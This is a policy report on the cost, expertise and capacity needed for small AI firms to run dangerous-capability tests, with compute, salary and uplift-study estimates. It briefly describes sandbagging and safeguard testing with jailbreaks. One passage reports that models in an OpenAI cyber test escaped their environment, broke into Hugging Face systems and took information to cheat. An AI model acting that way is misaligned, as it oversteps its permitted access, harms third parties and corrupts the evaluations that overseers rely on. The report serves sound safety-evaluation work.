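# Cost, expertise and capacity barriers to dangerous-capability testing for small AI firms

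## What is dangerous-capability testing, and what makes it rigorous?

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an AI model can give serious help with severe harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. Developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own models for this, and some governments run tests too. The European Union's AI Act makes some of this testing a legal duty. The tests require a good deal of computing, rare specialists, unusually deep access to the model and secure premises. All of these are hard for a company of ten or even two hundred people to get, so it matters what a proper test involves and which companies have a model that needs one.

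*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The danger therefore depends on the user as well as the model. A trained virologist and a curious teenager start with different knowledge, money and equipment, so the same answer from a model may help one of them a great deal and the other not at all. Testers want to know how much the model adds to what a particular user could already do.

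Two experiments that CSIS describes show that the result of a dangerous-capability test can depend heavily on what it measures. In one, people without expertise who used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. Writing a plan and carrying it out take different skills, so a developer that tested only the writing would have been far more worried than one that tested only the laboratory work.

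Ordinary quality testing, by contrast, checks whether a product's answers are accurate, its code runs and the service stays up. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. A high score in biology does not measure how much closer the model could bring a novice to making a weapon.

Red-teaming is easy to confuse with dangerous-capability testing. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a model or product cause harm. A red team hired to attack a shop's chatbot, for example, will try to make it leak customer data, insult people or promise refunds the shop never offered. This measures how well the product's defences hold, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures what the model could do for someone who got past them. A model may refuse every question about pathogens and still have the knowledge to answer. Nor does failing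 every red-team exercise show that a chatbot is dangerous in this sense, since the model it runs on may be too weak to help with anything seriously harmful. The methods overlap, because experts testing for dangerous capabilities often play the adversary themselves. But a small firm that has paid for a red-team report on its chatbot has usually not learned whether the underlying model could help with an attack.

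### A test programme from start to finish

Suppose a developer has a new model nearly ready for release and wants to know whether it would help a small criminal gang, with ordinary IT skills but no hacking experience, shut down a hospital's computer network.

The staff begin with a threat scenario, which describes who wants to do what and what stops them now. For the hospital case, they would write down the harmful outcome, the gang's existing skills and resources, and the bottleneck that the model might remove. CSIS would also have them record which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps the hospital's defenders. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reports in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that detailed scenarios often require highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. A government can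 get this information more easily than a start-up can. The institute argues that without such scenarios, nobody can translate test results into an assessment of risk.

The testers then design the tasks. They can't have the model attack a real hospital, so they build safe stand-ins. The AI Security Institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. A program can score these automatically by checking whether the model found the text. For biology, the testers might write questions about laboratory troubleshooting, or give people harmless procedures that require the same skills as dangerous ones. Experts in the field have to check that success at the stand-in tracks success at the harmful task. The tests also need to cover a range of skills, because the institute found that a model's performance can vary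 greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area doesn't show that the model would do poorly in the others.

Once the tasks are ready, testers begin elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability so that the test does not underrate it. A model that fails when given a bare question may succeed with better instructions, a few worked examples or access to a web browser. The AI Security Institute adjusts prompts and settings, gives the model extra training on the subject, and finds ways round its refusals. It also builds a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps. Testers practise these methods on a separate set of tasks, because tuning them on the scored tasks would overrate the model. Even with these methods, the institute wrote before February 2025 that it was still a long way from being able to claim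 that it had found the most a determined actor could get out of a model.

The runs themselves usually go from cheap to expensive. The AI Security Institute sorts them into three tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | How long the tests take |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
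| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes experiments with human participants | Several weeks |

A model that gets a worrying result in one tier moves up to the next. This saves work, but it relies on the lighter tests catching what the heavier ones would have caught. The institute says it is still an open scientific question whether they do. To save time and avoid wishful reading of the results, its staff write down their methods, scoring rules and the form of the expected findings before they receive the model. A second AI model marks open-ended answers against a rubric from human experts, whose own marks are used to check the second model's.

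Test runs also need to be isolated from outside systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their closed environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models took information that helped them cheat on the test.

A raw score means little without a human comparison. If the model solves 40% of the hospital exercises, the developer still needs to know how many an amateur and an expert would each solve alone. The most direct comparison is an uplift study, which measures how well people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without AI help. The result can depend on small choices, such as whether participants may use the internet, how long they have and whether they are paid to try hard. The AI Security Institute considers these studies too slow and too demanding to cover every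 worrying capability. It uses them to establish what level of ability should cause concern, then tracks models against that level with cheaper automated tests.

So far the testers have wanted the model to be as helpful as possible. Now they test the safeguards, which are the refusals, the input and output filters, and the monitoring. They attack them as the gang would, and as a more skilled ally of the gang might. If the developer's case for release is that the model could help the gang but the filters will prevent it, that case depends on the results of this stage.

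Someone then has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The EU's main reference for this is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 that sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Developers who sign it define measurable tiers of risk for each serious danger, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and leave a safety margin, partly because their tests may have missed some of the model's ability. If the risk is not acceptable, they hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

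Test results become outdated, so the last stage is to retest after changes. Further training, a new tool or more computing at the time of use can change a model's abilities. An outsider may also publish a better scaffold, which makes even an unchanged model more useful to an attacker. Under the European Commission's Code, a developer that deliberately makes a material change finishes the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it also updates its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose abilities have not changed.

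### What the Code of Practice counts as rigorous

A developer could go through all of those stages badly. Appendices 3.1 to 3.4 of the Code set out what doing them well means.

Appendix 3.1 divides scientific quality into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity when its result is accurate for the setting in which it took place. Large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions and close reading of the model's work all help to show this. Proof that the test questions never got into the training data also helps, because a model that had already seen the hospital exercises might remember the answers. A test has external validity when its result holds outside the test setting. A result from a practice network with no defenders watching it is weak evidence about a real hospital, and documenting such differences is one way for the developer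 to show external validity. A test is reproducible when other people can get consistent results using the same data and code.

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's text sets the level of elicitation. Developers have to use methods that are at least state of the art, match what attackers in the threat scenario could manage, and reflect the tools and scaffolds customers will probably use with the model. They also have to reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model does worse than it can because it has detected a test. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test safeguards under attack, for instance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its refusals) or with extra training that removes the refusals. They have to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more the decision to release depends on it.

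Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. The European Commission lists as indications of this expertise a relevant PhD or equivalent research record, authorship of a recognised test method, or three years' work in the field. Teams get adequate access to the model, which can include its internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They get enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers to find software bugs that make the model look weaker than it is. They also get appropriate time for testing, and the Code's example for most risks and methods is at least 20 business days.

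Dropping any one of these requirements undermines the others. A team can do little with four weeks of testing if the model's refusals are still in place, or with full access if nobody on the team understands virology. The standard also rises with the work of the richest laboratories, because the Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. It defines best practice by what providers of the most capable models accept among themselves.

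That wording was reasonable for the firms the drafters had in mind. The independent experts who chaired the work wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties, and they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models concerned. The European Commission's text allows lighter, automated checks between full assessments and makes some concessions to small firms elsewhere, but Appendices 3.1 to 3.4 contain no lower standard for them.

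### Which firms count as small

EU law takes its exact size limits for a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) from the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003). A small mid-cap (SMC) is a firm that has outgrown those limits but remains under a second set, which the law firm Steptoe gives in its summary of the amended AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both definitions to the AI Act in July 2026.

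| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance-sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small | Under 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized | Under 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Under 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

The SME category covers micro, small and medium-sized firms. To qualify, a firm must meet the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits. An AI laboratory with 200 staff, €20 million in sales and €500 million of investors' money in the bank is therefore still an SME, as long as it is independent of other firms.

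A firm's ownership can affect whether it counts as an SME. Under the European Commission's rules, a firm must add to its own staff and finances those of any company that controls it, and a proportional share of those of any company that holds 25% or more without control. A venture capital fund can usually hold 25% or more without being counted, provided that it does not control the firm. A start-up therefore tends to keep its SME status when it takes venture capital, but loses it if a technology giant buys it.

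A wider definition of small mid-caps is also being added to other EU laws, with limits of 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million on the balance sheet. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains the agreed text, which the European Parliament adopted on 24 November 2026, according to Radiocor's *Imprese*, an Italian wire report. It does not amend the AI Act, where the limit stays at 750 staff.

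### Why headcount says little about capability

These categories measure how much paperwork and expense a firm can bear, not what its models can do. Capability depends much more on the computing, data and methods that went into a model, and a firm can rent or download what others have paid to develop. The AI Security Institute chose which models to test partly by training compute, but acknowledged that even this was an imperfect guide that could miss risky systems. Headcount is a much worse guide. In the European Commission's Code, one recital makes scrutiny proportionate to risk and another allows compliance to be simplified according to a firm's size. These principles conflict when a small firm has a very capable model.

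Three invented firms make the problem concrete. All are illustrations, and none stands for a real company.

Firm A has 12 staff and builds a product on another company's model. It uses that model through an API, which lets its software send requests and receive answers. The firm does no training and never has a copy of the model.

Firm B has 30 staff. It starts with an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model has 70 billion of them. Firm B fine-tunes the model, or trains it further for a particular purpose, on 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

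Firm C has 200 staff and trains its own general-purpose model with about 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its most closely regulated class.

A rule of thumb puts Firms B and C on the same scale:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per training token. Roughly two occur while the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more while the training software works out how to correct the model. Firm B's fine-tuning therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Firm C uses nearly 24,000 times as much, enough to train a model of the same size (70 billion parameters) on about 24 trillion tokens.

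Firm B's own compute figure does not measure what its model can do, because most of the ability was already in the model it downloaded. If the original developer trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Firm B added one part in 15,000. That small addition could still matter a lot if it removed the model's refusals or taught it a specialist subject. Firm A has the fewest staff and used no training compute, but it may offer the most capable model of the three if its supplier is a frontier laboratory.

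## What does the computing cost?

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of what it costs to test AI models, though it did not look for dangerous capabilities. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The models worked as agents, using tools and taking many steps to finish a task. The 21,730 runs, each one attempt at one task, cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 a run.

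Putting one model through a whole benchmark once can cost thousands of dollars, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). It reports prices from $7.80 to $2,829 for GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and reasoning, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Most of that pays for running the model, at about $400 a paper. The rest pays for an AI marker, at $1,320, and chip rental.

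These benchmarks all measure general ability, and Kapoor and colleagues left cybersecurity out of their study. The costs are still informative because testers also pay for dangerous-capability tests by the token or by the hour of chip time.

### Prices for actual dangerous-capability tests

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published prices for part of its cyber testing in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One test is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to attack without human help. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At list prices, an attempt of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI makes ten attempts per model, so the totals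 would be about $850, $460 and $12.

AISI also uses narrower tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. It compared the models on 70 of these, with five attempts at each, for a total of 350. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and paid about $10 on average, and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 to nearly $100. At $10 each, 350 attempts would cost $3,500. Adding ten range attempts at $85 each brings the cost of running a serious cyber test to roughly $4,350 for a model priced like Opus.

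That sum pays only for the scored runs. Elicitation takes further runs on practice tasks before the scored ones. AISI keeps its tasks private, so a small firm would also have to build comparable tasks or find someone willing to share theirs.

A far higher figure also circulated in 2026, of $12,500 for one attempt at the range by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, or $125,000 for ten. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this figure comes from pricing all 100 million tokens as output, at $125 per million. Anthropic charged $25 per million for input, so 100 million input tokens would cost $2,500. The real bill was probably nearer $2,500, or below it, because an agent rereads its own history at each step, so most of what it processes is input. Sellers also charge only around a tenth of the normal price for text the model has recently processed, according to Gundlach, Lynch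 and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*.

Prices for autonomy tests, which measure how much long technical work a model can do alone, are harder to find. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model, but gives no price. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data, it replied that the data was not easy to supply. A partial price is available for RE-Bench, a set of seven AI-research tasks that METR draws on. Hugging Face puts the chip rental for one pass through all seven at $140 to $840. Six passes would cost $840 to $5,040, excluding the model's tokens.

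Biology question sets should be the cheapest of these tests to run. The most comparable public price is for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that a model from January 2025 could score 75% on it for an average of 30 cents a question. At that price, a developer could ask 1,000 biology questions eight times each for $2,400. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, which would cut the bill to $3.20. Computing is a small part of the cost of biological testing, which also needs experts and sometimes human trials.

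### Why bills differ so much

Most of these bills follow a simple formula:

computing bill ≈ tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Testing Opus on the cyber range costs $850 (1 × 10 × 100 million tokens × $0.85 per million tokens). The $0.85 is an average price across new input, repeated input and output.

Token prices vary widely between models. In September 2025, Kapoor and colleagues paid $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, 150 times the 10 cents they paid for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Someone choosing a model for a product can save money by picking a cheaper one, but a developer has to test its own model, whatever it costs to run.

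The scaffold can matter almost as much. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 experiment in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups. Paying more does not reliably produce a better result. On the web-browsing test in the live version of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577 and another 42% for $171. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities does not know in advance which scaffold will get the best performance from its model, so it may have to pay to test several.

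The cost also depends on the token budget, the limit at which testers stop an attempt. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model's ability. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last.

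The token budget used in testing can have a large effect on a safety judgement. In *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, AISI estimated that frontier models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could finish cyber tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, it estimated that they could equally reliably finish tasks that take a human about 14 hours.

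Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. Scores on a set of very hard mathematics problems rose by about 12 percentage points when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On one software-engineering benchmark, nearly doubling the budget to 30 million added only 0.3 points, and on a medical benchmark the models gained almost nothing beyond the usual 16,000 tokens. A tester with a new benchmark has to pay for at least one large-budget run to learn whether the extra tokens raise scores.

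Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. At 85 cents per million tokens, one attempt at a billion-token task would cost $850. Testing a single model on fifty such tasks, with ten attempts at each, would cost $425,000.

### Why one attempt is not enough

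A model can fail a task once and solve it the next time, so testers repeat their runs. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Consistency matters to a company buying such an agent, but an attacker may need the model to succeed only once.

A tester who runs too few attempts on the cyber range could easily miss a model's ability to complete the attack. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and NIST, the American standards agency, reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 did so in 1 of 10. If a model's true success rate is 10%, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is 0.9ⁿ, which is 90% for one attempt, 43% for eight and 35% for ten. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 attempts, which would cost about $2,500 for this one task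 at $85 per attempt.

Repeating every test becomes expensive across a large programme. Hugging Face calculates that running each test eight times would raise the cost of Princeton's leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench from $9,500 to more than $75,000. Princeton has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard while it studies reliability.

Testers also pay for runs they cannot use. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs, according to Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for one scaffold's runs when they discovered that test data had leaked into it and threw out all its results. METR often has to restart runs because its own infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. A small firm testing for the first time will probably waste at least as much.

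### Test cost and training cost

The leaderboard's $40,000 bill covered nine models, so one run cost about $4,400 per model, and eight runs would cost about $36,000. The estimate for AISI's cyber tests happens to be almost the same as for one run, at $4,350, so the leaderboard gives a reasonable idea of what a dangerous-capability test in one field costs, even though it measures something else.

To compare this with the cost of training, take the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 an hour. Its peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second. Assume that training achieves 40% of that, which gives:

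useful operations per hour = 0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18

At that rate, Firm B's fine-tuning (4.2 × 10^20 FLOP) takes about 290 chip-hours and costs roughly $730. Firm C's training run (10^25 FLOP) takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $17 million. Both costs exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

The $36,000 of testing is therefore about 49 times Firm B's training bill and 0.2% of Firm C's.

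Firm B might pay less than this, because the leaderboard's average includes some very expensive models. If its model cost a tenth of the average to run, eight repeats would cost $3,600, still about five times what it spent on training.

A smaller training budget does not make testing cheaper, because the number and length of the tasks depend on the danger being tested. Kapoor and colleagues' runs used over 2.5 billion tokens, or about 280 million per model. Running the tests eight times on one model would use 2.2 billion tokens, more than twice as many as Firm B used for fine-tuning. Firm B also has to run the whole 70-billion-parameter model on every token, although it paid for only a slight change to that model.

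Frequent updates make the imbalance worse. Hugging Face says that testing every version of Pythia, a family of 16 research models released with 154 saved versions each, could cost more than the original training. If Firm B updated its model every two months and repeated the full programme each time, it would spend $216,000 a year. The lighter checks that the EU's Code of Practice allows between full assessments would reduce this considerably. A funded company with 30 salaries to pay can afford $36,000 once a year. The computing bill is a much more serious obstacle for a firm that has to cover several dangers, test long tasks or retest often.

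### Rising costs at the frontier, falling costs behind it

In May 2025, Ben Cottier estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely testing of new AI capabilities would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". He gave no breakdown, and he was describing the effort to keep up with the frontier, not one company's bill for one model. The figure is plausible for that effort, since running a $425,000 set of week-long tasks on each of a few frontier models would reach it.

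Cottier also described the opposite trend, in which any given level of ability rapidly becomes cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

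Both trends can hold at once because Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed score, whereas a frontier laboratory keeps testing models with higher scores, which tend to be larger and to reason for longer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of running a model falls 10-fold, but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much computing, so it costs 10 times as much as the old one did. They found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as older levels of performance became much cheaper.

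Applying these rates to a $36,000 test bill gives very different costs a year later. The calculation is only an illustration, because the researchers measured the rates on general benchmarks.

| Model under test | Change in price over a year | Bill a year later | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score as before, average case | 13 times cheaper | $2,800 | Roodman and Bye |
| Same score, two years after a model first reached it | 4.7 times cheaper | $7,700 | Roodman and Bye |
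| Same score, in the lowest band of performance | 1.7 times cheaper | $21,000 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The best model available each year | 3 to 18 times dearer | $108,000 to $648,000 | Gundlach and colleagues |

The falling trend matters more for a small firm whose model trails the frontier. Its tests have to show whether the model has reached a level of ability that a frontier model reached some time ago, and that level has since become cheaper to run. AISI's comparison gives two examples from cybersecurity. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost 28 cents a task and Opus cost $12.50. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and cost $6.12 a task against $15.17. The older model cost about 45 times as much in the first case but only 2.5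 times as much in the second, so a firm's bill will depend heavily on which model it builds on.

Costs fall more slowly the further a firm is behind the leading developers. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 75 a year just after a model first reaches it, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. An older or weaker model may still need a large token budget. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on narrow cyber tasks, including one from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the cyber range, however, the oldest of five models stopped making progress early, and a tester could have saved money by ending the run at that point.

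Two things could cancel the saving. The Code of Practice's moving standard for elicitation may require a small firm to use larger token budgets as the richest laboratories adopt them. Attackers also benefit from lower prices. If the gang in the hospital scenario can spend $1,000 on an attempt, a 13-fold fall in price lets it buy 13 times as many tokens. To match that, a developer would have to raise its test's token limit 13-fold and would still pay $1,000 per attempt.

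## Which people, model access and secure facilities are needed, and what do they cost?

The $36,000 of computing for a round of tests is of little use without people who know what to test for, a version of the model that will answer their questions, and a safe place to run it, all of which are harder to buy than computing.

### The skills a testing team needs

The AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team includes machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and policy specialists, according to its 2026 job advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*.

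A small firm could manage with fewer people, but it would still need four kinds of skill. Subject experts write the tasks and judge the answers, because it can take a virologist to spot a mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail. Engineers handle elicitation, and threat modellers write the threat scenarios. Statisticians work out how many attempts or participants a test needs, and whether a difference in the results could be due to chance.

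These skills are hard to find in one person. For its biology post, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wants someone who has worked directly with biological AI models, writes good machine-learning code and knows enough molecular biology to tell whether a result makes scientific sense. In *Misuse Red Team*, its advert for people to attack safeguards, AISI mainly looks for research experience with language models and a publication record. An AI start-up may well already employ someone close to the second description. It is much less likely to have a virologist or a threat modeller, and a firm that tests for both biological and cyber dangers needs separate experts for each.

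Specialist organisations have trouble covering a single danger alone. The European Commission's AI Office chose a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). The other members include SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (SecureBio, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends consortia and subcontracting wherever one auditor lacks the expertise. It covers audits of whole frontier companies, which are broader than a test of one model, but the shortage of biologists who understand AI affects both.

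### What these people earn

Advertised pay varies widely between employers, with METR and The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, at opposite ends of the range. METR's pay ranges come from its adverts for *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* and *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. The Alan Turing Institute advertised a post in its Offensive Security Unit in 2026.

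| Employer | Work | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| The Alan Turing Institute | Offensive security | £45,505–£51,465 |
| AI Security Institute | Biological models, or attacks on safeguards | £65,000–£145,000 |
| METR | Research | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR | Running tests | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR | Securing its software and systems | $328,000–$579,000 |

METR's lowest salary figure is well above AISI's highest. According to METR's *Careers* page, its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI laboratories. METR's Elizabeth Barnes writes that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree, given what AI companies now offer (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). A start-up competes with the same companies for elicitation engineers. AISI's salaries show that some specialists will work for much less, but AISI can also offer them early access to frontier models, ample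 computing and influence over government policy.

Suppose Firm B, the 30-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, hires one person for each of the four skills. If it paid each of them £85,000, towards the lower end of AISI's scale, and matched AISI's pension contribution, the team would cost about £395,000 a year. At the bottom of METR's range for people who run tests, the same team would cost $1.14 million a year before benefits.

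A four-week test takes about a thirteenth of a working year, so the salaries for the test itself would come to about £30,000 on AISI's pay or $88,000 on METR's, which is broadly comparable to the computing bill. But Firm B can't easily hire a virologist for four weeks, and somebody has to build and check the tasks before the test begins. Hiring permanent staff would solve this, but it would make Firm B 13% larger and Firm A, which has 12 people, a third larger.

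### How much capacity outside evaluators have

A small firm could instead ask an external evaluator, an organisation independent of the firm, to test its model. The best-known evaluators are themselves small by headcount. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides leadership and policy staff. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile from a data aggregator, puts METR's 2025 budget at about $8.2 million. That figure is probably out of date, since 25 technical staff on $250,000 each would cost $6.25 million before any other spending.

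In its advert for people to run tests, METR also says that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require.

Governments have more money. AISI had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and is due to get £60 million a year until 2029/30, according to DSIT, the British science ministry. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that the EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The office expects about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027 if the budget allows, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).

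Public tenders give some idea of what a whole testing programme costs. The AI Office put €9.08 million into six contracts for technical help with assessing general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the values of four of them: €1.8 million for CBRN risks, €2 million for cyberattacks, €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million for harmful manipulation. Under the CBRN contract, FAR.AI and its partners will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models.

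A developer testing one model should pay much less than that, because it needs only part of the work. But even a tenth of the CBRN contract would be €180,000, several times the computing bill. Reviewing test methods also costs money. The British government valued a contract to review AISI's risk assessment methods at about £64,000, according to Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*.

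### What human comparisons take

Testers also have to find people to compare the model with. For the software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used results from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, recorded their screens and voices so that reviewers could check for cheating, and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR kept 286 of about 460 attempts, dropping failures, attempts at tasks outside the study and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Some tasks had no successful human attempt, so the researchers estimated how long a person would need.

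The seven RE-Bench tasks required 71 attempts by human experts in 2024. An evaluator can reuse results like these for every later model, which lowers the cost per model. A small firm that builds its own tasks for one product cannot spread the cost over a series of models.

An experiment with novices in a laboratory is far more demanding. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative public example, a trial with 153 participants that ran from June to August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels of containment.

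The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked on five harmless tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave no technical help, and the people marking the samples did not know which group had produced them.

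Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but chance could explain these differences. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models may therefore have helped a little, helped a lot or slightly hindered people.

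The trial had too few participants for such hard tasks. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with a one-sided 5% risk of a false alarm:

people per group ≈ 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With the expected success rates, this calculation gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 the researchers planned for. If AI doubled the success rate from the 6.6% they observed to 13.2%, they would need about 346 per group, or nearly 700 people in total.

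Hong and colleagues give no total cost, but the attendance figures allow a rough estimate of participants' wages. Participants came to 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, this would come to about $450,000, and to about $2 million in a trial with 700 people. Neither figure includes the laboratory, materials, equipment or researchers. Grants from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation supported the work, and staff at six large AI companies helped design and run it.

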